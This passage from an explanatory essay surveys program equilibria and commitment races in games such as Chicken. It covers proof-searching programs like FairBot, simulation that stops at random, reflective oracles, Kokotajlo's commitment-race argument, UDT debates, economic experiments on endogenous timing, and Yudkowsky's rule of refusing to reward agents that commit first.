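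### Programs with limited time

FairBot as described might never stop running, because arithmetic has infinitely many proofs and it could search them forever without finding a proof of cooperation. Critch and colleagues study programs that search only proofs of up to *k* characters. If *k* is too small, such a program may miss even an obvious fact. Ten characters, for example, are too few for a proof that an opponent that always defects will defect. A billion characters, or about 200,000 pages, should be enough.

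Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proof searches with a length limit. Roughly, if a proof within the limit would make a statement true, and the limit grows fast enough with *k*, then the statement has a proof once *k* is large enough. Two FairBots that search under such a limit therefore cooperate when *k* is large enough.

At several talks, the researchers asked about 100 computer science students and faculty what two limited FairBots would do, and around 95 percent wrongly guessed that they would run out of proofs and defect. The most common reason was that a proof about one program would have to describe the other's proof about the first, and so on, until it exceeded any limit. But a proof that refers to itself doesn't have to include all those levels. Others try to reduce the problem to a smaller *k*, as if the programs were playing an earlier round, but each program only searches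 for a proof about what its actual opponent will do. Once someone has chosen the programs and their limits, each program has to stop and return one answer, so cooperation and defection can't both be possible outcomes.

The same method resolves the regress of conditional cooperation, in which each agent wants the other to cooperate only if it cooperates itself. Critch and colleagues consider a program that cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Two of these programs also cooperate with each other when *k* is large enough, even though they seem likely to wait for each other forever.

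Searching through every possible proof would take far too long, because the number of proofs grows exponentially with their length. A program could finish in a fraction of a second if it checked the right proof first, but its designer would need some idea of what to look for. If the opponent's code is hard to analyse, as with a large neural network, a suitable proof may be very hard to find.

### Simulation that stops at random

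A program can also run its opponent's code, even if it can't prove anything about that code. In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld found a simple way to keep two such programs from simulating each other forever. His program cooperates with a small probability ε without looking at the opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and copies what the simulation does.

Suppose ε is 5 percent and the program plays its copy. It usually simulates the copy, which usually simulates it in turn. Each new run has a 5 percent chance of cooperating immediately, so the chain ends after about 19 simulations on average. The last run cooperates, the run that simulated it makes the same move, and so on back to the original program.

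If the opponent always defects, Oesterheld's program cooperates only 5 percent of the time. With Dai's payoffs, the opponent gets 6 × 0.05 + 1 × 0.95 = 1.25, compared with 5 if it cooperates. The opponent gains nothing by cooperating only when simulated, because a program can't tell whether it is being simulated.

A version for Chicken Swerves 5 percent of the time and otherwise simulates the other driver and copies its move. Two copies of this program always Swerve, and each gets 3. A program that always goes Straight crashes against it 95 percent of the time, so its expected payoff is only 4 × 0.05 = 0.2. Neither driver goes logically first. Each run comes after the one it simulates, but both programs appear at many points in the chain of simulations, and chance decides where the chain ends.

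With three players, a program might simulate both of the others. Each run would then start two more, and if ε is 5 percent, the process has about a 5 percent chance of finishing. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) avoids this by giving all the programs the same endless list of random numbers between 0 and 1. A program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts immediately. Otherwise, it removes one or more numbers from the front of the list and simulates the programs with the rest. Every simulation has a lower count than the program that started it, so the process must end. The programs can also use the count as a shared clock to determine which decisions come earlier.

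Their example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces shows why the clock has to be shared. If all three cooperate, each gets 10. A lone defector gets 14 and leaves the others with nothing, unless both of them hire lawyers, and then everyone gets 9. If only one hires a lawyer, the defector still gets 14. With shared random numbers, the pirates can cooperate in equilibrium because the other two notice a defection at the same point and both hire lawyers.

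Suppose each pirate's program has its own random numbers. The first pirate could choose to defect only when its own count is high. The others would notice only if their counts were even higher, since they see what the first pirate does at earlier points in the process. For the first two pirates to deter each other, each would have to be later than the other most of the time, which is impossible. Cooper and colleagues prove that no choice of probabilities makes deterrence work, even for a much wider class of programs that use the others' code only by running it. In this case, the players need something in common beyond each other's code.

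### Repeated games inside a single game

Oesterheld's method turns a single game into something like a repeated game. Each simulation resembles an earlier round, and the program responds to what happened in it. Demski argued more generally that in logical time, all games are repeated games. An agent tries to forecast a decision by looking at similar decisions that are simple enough to work out, including the same game played by agents that have had less time to think. The real game comes logically after all of these, even if the agents meet only once.

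Agents that think this way can use tit-for-tat, a strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's previous move. In a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, the "previous move" is what the opponent would have done with less time to think. If each agent cooperates because the other would have cooperated with less time to think, both cooperate in the real game.

But repeated games have many equilibria. Agents that always cooperate can be in equilibrium, as can agents that almost always defect. Demski also pointed out that an agent's early moves teach the other agent what to expect, so it is hard to say how an agent should balance doing well now against influencing what the other learns.

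In Chicken, each driver wants to teach the other that it will go Straight. One reader suggested that agents could practise a game many times without remembering the individual rounds, which would stop them from rewarding or punishing earlier moves. Demski replied that an agent could still learn to go Straight by checking whether this causes the other to learn to Swerve. If both drivers do this, each has a reason to keep going Straight until the other gives in, so they are again competing to go first. More practice doesn't help, because repeating a repeated game only makes it longer.

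Demski also considered agents based on logical induction, which learn from what similar agents do in similar situations. They end up roughly in a correlated equilibrium, where each player follows a shared signal because it expects the other to follow it too. In Chicken, the signal could work like a traffic light, assigning Straight to one driver and Swerve to the other. Neither driver would gain by ignoring it, but they would disagree about who should go Straight.

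### An oracle that both players consult

Ordinary game theory already assumes that each player can respond to the other's strategy. Demski described this as each player being logically later than the other. If neither player randomises, this circular dependence can lead to a contradiction. In matching pennies, for example, the player who wants the coins to differ would predict heads and choose tails, but the other player would predict this and choose tails too.

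Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, show that the loop of mutual prediction is consistent if the predictions can be random. They describe an oracle, a device that answers questions about programs that can consult it. A program might ask whether another will return 1 with a probability above 50 percent. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is higher and no if it is lower, but may answer at random if it is exactly 50 percent.

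Letting the oracle randomize its answers avoids a version of the liar paradox. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether the program is more likely than not to return 1, and then does the opposite. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always return 0, and if it always answered no, the program would always return 1, so the oracle would be wrong in both cases. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program returns 1 half the time, and either answer is allowed.

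When two CDT agents play Chicken and ask this oracle which choice has the higher expected payoff, it can answer Straight to the first driver and Swerve to the second, because each is then making the best response. It can also do the reverse, or answer Straight to each driver half the time, since both choices then have an expected payoff of 2. These are the three Nash equilibria of the game. Fallenstein and colleagues prove more generally that agents of this kind that share a reflective oracle always play a Nash equilibrium, and that for every Nash equilibrium there is an oracle that produces it.

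Neither driver goes first, since each responds to what the other will do. But the oracle determines which equilibrium they reach, and each driver would prefer an oracle that leads the other to Swerve.

Later work showed that an ordinary program can approximate some of these oracles by repeatedly revising its answers, although it may never know when it has reached the final one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses reflective oracles to study players that learn about each other. If each player starts by giving some probability to the strategies the others really use, their play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium. The paper acknowledges that its critical assumption, that all the players use the same oracle, is hard to justify. In Chicken, if the drivers used different oracles, each favouring its own driver, both would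 go Straight.

### Three programs for Chicken

Proof search helps show what designers would choose in Chicken, because small changes to a program have clear effects. The simplest program, *always Straight*, ignores its opponent. The other two search for a proof that the opponent will Swerve, but respond to the result in opposite ways.

*Swerve-by-default* goes Straight if it finds a proof that the opponent will Swerve, and otherwise Swerves. This seems sensible, because it always makes the best response to what it has proved and avoids a crash when it is unsure. Suppose it plays a copy of itself. A proof within the search limit that the copy Swerves would make both programs go Straight, so it would prove a false statement. If the axioms prove only true statements, no such proof exists. Both programs therefore find no proof, Swerve and get 3. There is a proof that they Swerve, which consists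 of running the search to the end and showing that it fails, but it is longer than the search limit.

That longer proof matters if the two programs have very different limits. A program that can check long enough proofs could work through the other's whole search, prove that the other will Swerve, and go Straight. It would get 4, and the weaker program would get 1.

Even with equal limits, a pair of Swerve-by-default programs is not an equilibrium. Against always Straight, Swerve-by-default finds no proof that its opponent will Swerve, so it Swerves and gets 1. The other designer can therefore replace Swerve-by-default with always Straight and get 4 instead of 3.

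A designer can remove this gain by submitting *Straight-by-default*, which Swerves if it finds a proof that the opponent will Swerve, and otherwise goes Straight. This is FairBot adapted to Chicken. By Löb's theorem, two of these agents with large enough proof-search limits each prove that the other will Swerve, so both Swerve and get 3. Straight-by-default never Swerves unless its opponent does, so no opponent can get more than 3 against it, and Always Straight gets 0.

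Straight-by-default also beats Swerve-by-default. Suppose Straight-by-default found a proof that Swerve-by-default will Swerve. Straight-by-default would then Swerve, and Swerve-by-default could prove this by checking the same proof. Swerve-by-default would therefore go Straight, which contradicts the proof. So Straight-by-default finds no such proof and goes Straight. Swerve-by-default then has no proof that its opponent will Swerve, so it Swerves. This holds as long as Swerve-by-default can search somewhat longer proofs than its opponent, so here too more computing power doesn't help.

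The result is less certain when the limits are closer. A similar question is open for the Prisoner's Dilemma. Critch and colleagues conjecture that a limited FairBot would defect against a program that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect, and that this program would cooperate.

The table gives the payoffs for each pair of programs, assuming limits large enough for these arguments to work. The row designer's payoff comes first.

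| | Column submits always Straight | Column submits Swerve-by-default | Column submits Straight-by-default |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row submits always Straight** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Row submits Swerve-by-default** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row submits Straight-by-default** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

There are three equilibria in which the designers don't randomise. Both can submit Straight-by-default and get 3, or either can submit always Straight while the other submits Swerve-by-default. In each case, neither designer could do better with any other program, even one not in the table.

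The table gives some reason to prefer Straight-by-default. It does at least as well as always Straight against every program listed, and better against a copy of itself. If both designers rule out always Straight, Straight-by-default is better than Swerve-by-default whatever the other submits, so both submit it and get 3. But this argument depends on which programs are in the table. Someone could write a program that Swerves against the exact code of always Straight and goes Straight against everything else. Always Straight would get 4 against it, while Straight-by-default would crash and get 0. As Barasz and colleagues point out, a program can reward or punish any feature of another program's code, so no program does best against every opponent.

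### The folk theorem

Tennenholtz proved a folk theorem that shows how wide the range of program equilibria is. As Cooper and colleagues state it, a set of payoffs is possible in a program equilibrium if and only if the players can get those payoffs through some choice of strategies, which may be random, and each player gets at least what it could secure if the others did everything they could to hold its payoff down.

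In Chicken, the worst one driver can do to the other is go Straight. The other can then Swerve and get 1, so any achievable pair of payoffs that gives each driver at least 1 is possible in a program equilibrium. These pairs include (3,3), (4,1) and (1,4).

The designers can enforce a particular outcome by submitting programs that recognise each other's code and make the moves that produce it, but go Straight against any other program. A designer who submits a different program gets at most 1, and each of these outcomes gives them at least that much.

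Many possibilities lie in between. Suppose the column driver always Swerves, and the row driver goes Straight with probability *x* and otherwise Swerves. The row driver expects 3(1 − *x*) + 4*x* = 3 + *x*, and the column driver expects 3(1 − *x*) + 1*x* = 3 − 2*x*. If *x* is 1/2, they get 3.5 and 2. Every value of *x* from 0 to 1 gives a different program equilibrium, and the row designer prefers higher values while the column designer prefers lower ones.

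Reading source code makes better outcomes possible but doesn't rule out worse ones. Even the randomised outcome of 2 each is a program equilibrium, although both designers would prefer 3.

The methods in this section also support different outcomes. Cooper and colleagues show that simulation with a shared list of random numbers supports every set of payoffs in which each player does strictly better than its guaranteed minimum. Without the shared list, simulation can't support everything that comparing code can, as the pirate example shows. Comparing code supports the widest range, but only if the designers have already agreed on which programs to recognise.

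Barasz and colleagues saw this problem when they considered extending FairBot to other games. They wrote that similar programs would turn any finite game between them into a coordination or bargaining problem, and that their work gave no insight into how to resolve it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, FairBot's designers can both aim for mutual cooperation. In Chicken, mutual Swerving is a natural compromise, but a designer who expects the other to give way would rather go straight and get 4.

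The programs therefore don't have to race to commit, because each can respond to the other without either going first, but their designers still might. If the row designer visibly and irrevocably submits always Straight, the column designer's best response is a program that Swerves. If the column designer has already submitted Straight-by-default, the row designer does best by accepting a payoff of 3. Each designer therefore has a reason to choose a program before seeing the other's, but if one chooses always Straight and the other chooses Straight-by-default, both get 0.

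## The race to commit before learning about the other

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argued that any agent that can bind itself and expects others to learn about it is under pressure to commit early. The agent only has to realise that learning about the others may make it give way to them, even if there is no designer or deadline.

### Why waiting is costly

The argument concerns agents that Kokotajlo calls consequentialists, which choose acts entirely by their expected consequences. Such an agent doesn't care how its options came about, so if someone has deliberately taken away the good ones, it picks the best of what is left. Kokotajlo calls these agents cowards because they give in to credible threats, and bullies because they threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and not retaliate.

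Reputation usually limits the advantage of committing first. A child who hands over lunch money to a bully today may lose it again tomorrow, so even a consequentialist might refuse. But reputation matters less when the stakes of a single encounter are high enough, and whoever commits first can then largely control what the other does.

Here too, moving first means committing before learning about the others, regardless of clock time. Each agent learns about the others on its own timeline and adapts to the commitments it has learned of so far. If it commits while it knows nothing about the others, its commitment can't be a response to theirs. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) makes the same point about bargaining, where an agent that waits to find out what the other demands loses the chance to influence that demand. Bluffing doesn't help if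 the others can follow the agent's reasoning, so the agent has to actually bind itself.

One reader suggested that a driver in Chicken could put on a blindfold, making the driver much like Schelling's party that no message can reach. The opponent would then gain nothing by throwing out the steering wheel, because the driver wouldn't see it. The driver could also add a laser scanner that detects whether the other car has swerved. The reply was that a driver who refuses to look is also committing to act on whatever they believed beforehand. Whether to add the scanner depends on what each driver expects the other to do, so two drivers who both guess wrong can still crash.

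### Two definitions of bullying

Agents that commit early may do so before they know about each other. In Kokotajlo's example, two AI systems think briefly about game theory and then alter themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One counts a demand as bullying if it exceeds what the Nash bargaining solution would give, and the other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. Many years later they meet, and their commitments lock them into all-out war.

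The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions are standard definitions of a reasonable agreement. The Nash solution maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to gain. In Chicken, the drivers are in the same position, and both solutions select the outcome where each driver Swerves.

Suppose A and B can share $90 if they agree and get nothing otherwise, and B has no use for more than $45. The Nash solution gives each $45, because that split maximizes the product of their shares. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives A $60 and B $30, because A could hope for $90, twice as much as B. If A has committed to the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution and B to the Nash solution, each regards the other's claim as bullying. Their claims add up to $105, and neither agent can lower its own.

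If the agents had chosen the opposite definitions, their claims would have totaled only $75 and would not have conflicted. They conflict because each agent adopted the standard that favors it, as we should expect from agents that commit for their own benefit.

One objection is that a clever agent would foresee this and make a better commitment. Kokotajlo replied that the pressure to commit early makes agents commit before they are clever enough to do that. He compared this to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either passing, which makes a pot of money grow, or stopping and taking most of it. Both gain if they keep passing, but each wants to stop just before the other does. Similarly, the agents would all benefit from learning more before anyone committed, but each benefits from committing a little sooner than the rest.

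He also considered the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people. But people can't make arbitrary lifelong commitments, while a program might do so by altering its own code. As a toddler, one of his friends used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and he noted that this could have gone badly if she had been able to bind herself to the threat. He was not certain that commitment races would be a big problem and described his claims as "weakly held", though in 2020 he added that he thought the subject was among the most important to think about.

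### A model of committing and looking

The model below is only an illustration and uses the payoffs for Chicken. Two agents each decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to commit to Straight or to look first. An agent that looks learns whether the other has committed, and if the other has, it Swerves. If both look, they reach some arrangement that gives each an average payoff of *v*.

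| | Column commits | Column looks |
|---|---|---|
| **Row commits** | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| **Row looks** | 1, 4 | *v*, *v* |

Suppose the other agent commits with probability *c*. Committing then has an expected payoff of 4(1 − *c*), and looking has one of *v*(1 − *c*) + 1*c*. An agent is willing to randomise only if these are equal, so 4 − 4*c* = *v* − *vc* + *c*. This gives

*c* = (4 − *v*)/(5 − *v*),

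and each agent expects a payoff of 4/(5 − *v*).

The best outcome for two agents on equal terms is for both to Swerve, which makes *v* equal to 3. Each then commits half the time and has an expected payoff of 2, and a quarter of encounters end in a crash. These figures match the randomised equilibrium of ordinary Chicken because, with *v* = 3, the two games have the same payoff table, with "looks" in place of "Swerves". Although the agents can find out everything about each other and would cooperate perfectly if both looked, they do no better than two drivers who can't see each other.

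Two agents that look may also fail to cooperate and play the randomised equilibrium instead, which makes *v* equal to 2. Each agent then commits two thirds of the time and has an expected payoff of 4/3. Both commit and crash in 4/9 of encounters. They also crash in a quarter of the encounters in which both look, for a total of 17/36, or nearly half. If neither could commit early, each would have an expected payoff of 2. For any *v* between 1 and 4, both agents are worse off with the option to commit early than if neither had it.

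The model also has two equilibria in which one agent always commits and gets 4 while the other always looks and gets 1. As in Chicken, the agents would need some way to decide which one commits.

Agents commit less often when a crash is worse. If *v* is 3 and each agent loses 98 in a crash instead of getting 0, each commits only one time in a hundred. They crash once in 10,000 encounters and expect 2.98 each. But this holds only if each agent knows how likely the other is to commit. An agent that thinks the chance is slightly below one in a hundred will always commit, and if both make this mistake, both lose 98. Kokotajlo is concerned about agents that commit before they have had time to form accurate beliefs, so the equilibrium probably understates the danger of the race.

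The model simplifies in ways that might change the result. Its agents choose once between committing and looking, while a real agent would decide how long to think and might learn about the other along the way. They also can't commit to rules, such as the Straight-by-default program, against which a commitment to Straight gets 0. The model also assumes that an agent that looks always gives way to one that has committed.

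### Firms that choose when to move

Economists studied nearly the same game decades earlier. Hamilton and Slutsky's *Endogenous timing in duopoly games* (1988, journal version 1990) considers two competing firms that choose when to act as well as what to do. Huck, Müller and Normann (1999), in *To commit or not to commit*, describe the version closest to a commitment race. In the first of two periods, a firm can fix its output without knowing what the other is doing, or wait to see what the other does. If both wait, they choose at the same time in the second period.

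Huck and colleagues used a market in which the price is 30 minus total output and each unit costs 6 to produce. If one firm commits to 12 units and the other waits, the second firm's best response is to produce 6, so the first earns 72 and the second earns 36. If both wait, each produces 8 units and earns 64. If both commit to 12, neither makes a profit, much as both drivers crash in a game of Chicken when both commit to going straight.

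Without randomisation, this game has three equilibria. In two of them, one firm leads and the other follows. In the third, both commit to 8 units at the start, but Hamilton and Slutsky excluded this one because waiting is never worse than committing to 8 and is sometimes better. The theory therefore predicts a leader and a follower, but not which firm will lead.

The firms can also randomise. In one equilibrium of the whole-number version that Huck and colleagues tested, each firm commits to 10 units with probability 2/5 and otherwise waits. Each then expects to earn 58, compared with 64 if both always waited, so the option to commit early again leaves both worse off.

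People rarely reached the outcome the theory predicts. In the main part of the experiment, 30 students played 30 rounds against randomly chosen opponents. They committed in the first period 61 percent of the time, but fewer than one in ten of those commitments were to the leader's output of 12. Followers should make less when the leader makes more, but on average they made slightly more. A straight line fitted to their choices suggests that a leader who made 12 units would face a follower making about 8.8 instead of 6. The leader would then earn about 38, far less than if both had waited, and the follower would earn about 8 less than by making 6.

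Differences in how far ahead people think may explain part of this. In *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Behavior in the Action Commitment Game*, Carvalho and Santos-Pinto (2013) analysed players who reason to different depths. For realistic average depths, the equilibria with a full leader and follower disappear. Firms may choose the same outputs as in the simultaneous game, sometimes after a delay, or one may commit to an output between that level and a leader's. People also delay more than theory predicts when they must make a binding announcement of when they will produce. In the experiment reported in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly*, theory predicted that both firms would choose the first period, but a substantial proportion chose the second.

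Several assumptions behind the economic theory fail for agents that reason about each other. Hamilton and Slutsky assume that the game has only one equilibrium without randomisation when the players move at the same time, so a firm knows what to expect if both wait. Chicken has two, so the model above left *v* open. The firms also share a first period, during which the rules prevent either from seeing the other's choice. Two programs have no common first period, and one may work out what the other has committed to while still considering its own commitment.

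A firm can also safely study the market for as long as it likes before the first period, because doing so won't reveal its rival's output. But an agent that studies a game against another program may discover that program's commitment just by thinking about what such programs do. Huck and colleagues report that when one firm has lower costs, one method of choosing among the equilibria makes that firm the leader. The logical order, by contrast, can favour the weaker reasoner.

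### Adopting UDT as a set of commitments

Kokotajlo thought UDT could make the race especially dangerous. An agent that adopts UDT fixes its response to everything it might later see, which is like making many commitments at once.

Suppose an agent faces the two options in the model above, with *v* = 3, and expects others to read its policy. A policy of always going Straight gets 4 instead of 3 against an opponent that looks, and 0 instead of 1 against one that has already committed. The policy looks worthwhile if the agent thinks that fewer than half of its opponents have committed. But the agent will then go Straight even when it sees that its opponent has already committed, and the two will crash.

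This crash differs from Agent Simulates Predictor, where the agent that ignores what it could calculate receives the million itself. *Two Types of Updatelessness* separates problems of that kind from those like counterfactual mugging, in which the benefit goes to other possible versions of the agent that it no longer believes exist. A UDT driver about to crash faces the second kind of problem, because going Straight helped only the versions of it that met someone willing to Swerve.

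If an agent already believes, when it adopts UDT, that others have committed to certain demands, its best policy under UDT may be to give in to them. It therefore has a reason to adopt UDT before it learns what others will demand. Kokotajlo writes that he once resolved to be updateless from then on and was later glad that he couldn't really bind himself. He had no clear example of what would have gone wrong, but he had become more suspicious of commitments that merely seem good.

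According to Demski, a UDT agent tries to set the rules before anyone else can, so that everyone has to react to them, but it would also like to know in detail how they will react. He described a meeting between two such agents as "a race to make the most uninformed decision."

A reader of Kokotajlo's post thought that UDT should make the race unnecessary. Instead of committing early, an agent could wait until a situation arose and then do what it would have committed to beforehand, had it considered the situation then with its present intelligence. This is hard to define because the agent's present intelligence includes what it has learned about similar situations, and perhaps about this opponent. Someone would have to specify which knowledge to remove so that the agent lost the facts it should not respond to but kept its wisdom.

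### A weak agent directing a stronger one

Scott Garrabrant explained in *Logical Updatelessness as a Robust Delegation Problem* (2017) why updatelessness is harder for facts an agent calculates than for facts it observes. In the simple models where updatelessness is clearly defined, the agent knows every logical consequence of its beliefs from the start. It can learn which way a coin fell, but it never becomes a better reasoner. It can therefore list in advance what to do after each possible observation, and its later selves can follow the list without thinking.

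A real agent learns logical facts over time, so its later selves reason better than it does now. It can't list every fact they might prove and decide how they should respond to each, because it doesn't yet understand many of those facts. It therefore has to choose a complicated program to run in the future rather than a simple policy. This makes an agent that is updateless about logic like a limited agent trying to direct a more powerful one it doesn't understand. Garrabrant called this a problem of robust delegation, and his usual example is a person directing an AI.

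An agent will never disagree with its past self only if a single set of instructions controls it throughout. The instructions must be simple enough for the early agent to follow, and the later agent must use its greater abilities to serve them. In a commitment race, the early agent has an incentive to write the instructions as soon as possible, when it is least able to judge what they will lead to. If it waits, it may write better ones, but it may first learn of the other agent's commitments and respond to them.

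Nobody seems to have found a way to avoid this. In 2023 Wei Dai listed seven problems that work on UDT had revealed, including the three-program game in which the CDT agent does best. He also noted that commitment races extend into logical time, and that it isn't clear how to make the obvious idea of logical updatelessness work. He knew of no definitive solution to any of the seven and was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.

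A researcher working on infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose beliefs can leave some probabilities open, disputed that the problems were wide open. In the researcher's approach, each agent starts by demanding its best possible payoff and gradually lowers its demand until some group of agents can guarantee what its members want. Two identical agents in Chicken would both end up Swerving for 3, but an agent that lowers its demand more slowly than the other is more likely to go Straight. If the agents can choose how quickly to lower their demands, they face something like Chicken again, except that the advantage comes from lowering demands slowly rather than committing first. The work was unpublished, and the researcher corrected some of the claims about it during the discussion.

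The same researcher argued that no theory could avoid some choice of this sort. Any sensible agent will Swerve if it meets a rock marked "Straight", so the rock gets 4. Suppose an ideal theory led to exactly one outcome in every game. Two agents using it in Chicken would have to get the same payoff, which is at most 3, so the rock would do better against one of these agents than the other agent would. Dai replied that a rock isn't a decision theory. His puzzle was that an agent with a real decision theory, CDT, could have a good reason not to adopt UDT.

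### Does updatelessness remove the trade-off?

Some people expect sufficiently intelligent agents to avoid commitment races by being updateless. Martín Soto argued in 2024 that this is unlikely, because updateless agents with different starting beliefs may adopt incompatible policies.

His argument begins with a trade-off that a single agent also faces. Suppose a counterfactual mugging is decided by the trillionth digit of pi. The agent does best, judged by its starting beliefs, if its choice doesn't depend on the digit. But knowing the digit could be useful elsewhere, for instance if a quiz host asks for it. The agent might calculate the digit for the quiz and then forget it, but this works only if it knows in advance what the digit will be useful for.

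In Chicken, an agent that responds to the other driver can always avoid a crash, but it lets the other driver control what it does. An agent can lose the first-mover advantage even without seeing the other's move, because thinking about what the other might do is already a rough simulation. Even a few thoughts about the incentives may reveal that the other will go Straight. An agent that foresees this might commit to Straight after a moment's thought. If both agents believe that the other will probably give way, both commit and crash.

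Soto argued that if an agent learns everything first and then decides which information to use, the same problem arises in making that decision. If the agent decides based on everything it has learned, others can still influence it through what it learned. If it decides in advance, it is being updateless and has to rely on its earlier beliefs. The framework he and Demski built around logical inductors left open the same choice of what the agent should respond to. In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, the agent faces a version of this choice because it must decide how early to pick its policy. Soto saw open-minded updatelessness, a proposal for revising commitments, as a way to choose better partial commitments but not to escape the trade-off.

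Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent has no reason to fear information. It responds to what it learns as its past self would have wanted, so learning can't hurt it unless another agent accepts a loss to punish it for learning. Soto agreed that his description of updateless agents as scared to learn was a caricature, but argued that an agent still has to decide, before learning a fact, whether its act should depend on that fact. In the model above with *v* = 3, an agent that expects 40 percent of opponents to have committed would ignore what it sees and go Straight, while one that expects 60 percent would look and respond. Both act correctly on their starting beliefs and neither refuses to learn, but two agents of the first kind would crash.

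Another reader proposed a compromise: an agent would ignore its observations when choosing a policy but always use what it calculates. It would still take one box in an ordinary Newcomb's problem, and it would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto doubted that agents would always agree on where observation ends and calculation begins. More importantly, such an agent would swerve if it calculated that its opponent would go straight, so others might still exploit it. The reader accepted that the compromise would lose some value, but thought this acceptable because the alternative is so messy. This seems reasonable if few agents try to exploit such behaviour, but the argument for commitment races is that some will.

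People also disagreed about whether greater intelligence would solve the problem. Soto pointed out that as a Go program improves, it gets better at beating humans but not at beating a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. He thought bargaining was more like playing the copy, since smarter agents can find better ways to cooperate but also better ways to take a little more for themselves. Their ability to cooperate might grow faster, though he had seen no convincing argument that it does. He also considered whether races would eliminate agents that commit early. An agent that stakes everything on its starting beliefs may not survive for long, but one that always responds to others may lose most of its resources to those that don't.

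Soto thought it less than 50 percent likely that most superintelligent systems would settle on the same high degree of updatelessness and easily avoid commitment races. He allowed that many facts may be safe to learn in practice, and that agents might recognise them before a race begins. But he denied that any one rule could identify the safe facts for every set of starting beliefs.

The trade-off is worst for an agent that always makes the best response to whatever it learns. Learning that the other driver will go Straight doesn't force an agent to Swerve. Yudkowsky replied to Kokotajlo that a sensible agent wouldn't reward the other for having committed.

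## Refusing to reward the agent that went first

An agent gains by committing first only if the others give in. Yudkowsky argued that commitment races therefore happen only between agents that act foolishly when they meet someone who seems committed. In his view, an agent that learns of a commitment can respond in a way that leaves the agent who made it no better off for having done so.

His example was the ultimatum game, again with $10 to divide. If the responder thinks $5 each is fair and the other agent demands *d* dollars, where *d* is more than 5, the responder accepts with probability just under 5/*d*. The demander's expected payoff is then just under *d* × 5/*d* = 5 dollars however much it demands, so it does best by asking for $5. Making the same demand earlier doesn't change this.

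The table uses a probability of exactly 5/*d*. In practice the responder would accept slightly less often.

| Demand | Chance of acceptance | Demander expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5 | $5 |
| $6 | 83% | $5 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $5 | $2.14 |
| $9 | 56% | $5 | $0.56 |

Refusing costs the responder money, since it would get $4 instead of $3.33 if it always accepted a demand for $6. But if other agents knew that it accepted any demand, they would soon demand $9. Refusing every unfair demand would also remove the incentive to make one, but the responder would get nothing from an agent that had made an honest mistake about what was fair.

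One reader suggested accepting each offer with a probability equal to the share offered, so the responder would accept $4 out of $10 with probability 0.4. The demander would still do best by proposing an even split, but the responder would reject that split half the time, leaving each with an expected $2.50. Yudkowsky's responder accepts about as often as it can without making an unfair demand worthwhile. The demander must not be able to predict this responder's random choice. Otherwise, it could ask for $9 only when it foresaw that the responder would accept.

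The rule also fails if the demander can try again. Suppose it asks for $9 and, if refused, asks for $5. It gets $9 with probability 5/9 and $5 otherwise, an average of $7.22, which leaves the responder with an average of $2.78. The responder can prevent this by refusing all later offers too, but it would then lose some honest trades, for example with an agent that comes back because its other options turned out worse than it had thought. Nobody in the discussion had a way to tell such an agent from one testing the rule.

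### Refusal in Chicken

In Chicken, the natural fair outcome is for both drivers to Swerve and get 3. A driver who follows the rule Swerves against an opponent that Swerves, although going Straight would get them more. Against an opponent that has committed to Straight, the driver goes Straight with probability *q*. The committed opponent's expected payoff is then 4(1 − *q*), which is less than 3 if *q* exceeds 1/4.

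A driver who goes Straight slightly more than a quarter of the time has an expected payoff of about 0.75, compared with 1 for always Swerving, so it gives up about 0.25 to remove the opponent's gain. Straight-by-default, the proof-searching program that never Swerves unless its opponent does, removes the gain by crashing every time, so it gives up the whole 1.

In the earlier model, each agent either commits to Straight or looks first. Suppose now that an agent that looks and finds that the other has committed goes Straight 26 percent of the time, and that if both agents look, both Swerve.

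| | Column commits | Column looks |
|---|---|---|
| **Row commits** | 0, 0 | 2.96, 0.74 |
| **Row looks** | 0.74, 2.96 | 3, 3 |

Under this rule, looking yields a higher payoff than committing, whatever the other agent does. If the other agent looks, looking yields 3 instead of 2.96, and if the other agent has committed, looking yields 0.74 instead of 0. Neither agent has a reason to try to commit first, as long as each expects the other to follow the rule.

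When a crash is worse, the other driver can refuse less often, but this doesn't reduce its expected loss from refusing. If each driver loses 98 in a crash, the committed driver expects 4 − 102*q*, so the other has to go Straight only about one time in a hundred. This still lowers the refusing driver's expected payoff by about 0.97, nearly all of the 1 it could have had by Swerving.

### Threats and offers

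An agent that refused every demand would also refuse to pay its rent. That refusal wouldn't discourage landlords from evicting tenants who don't pay, because a landlord is better off letting the home to someone else.

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, drew this distinction for statements of the form "I shall do X unless you do Y". He called the statement a warning if doing X would be worse for the listener but not for the speaker, and a threat if it would be worse for both. The landlord gives a warning. Someone who promises to blow up an island and themselves with it makes a threat, and has a reason to make it only if it might change what the listener does.

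An offer is different because the listener can gain by accepting it. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, the driver makes an offer, and a traveller who refuses it on principle dies. A demand for $6 out of $10 is partly an offer, because both sides gain from a deal, and partly a threat, because the demander would lose by walking away from an even split. Yudkowsky's responder therefore sometimes accepts it.

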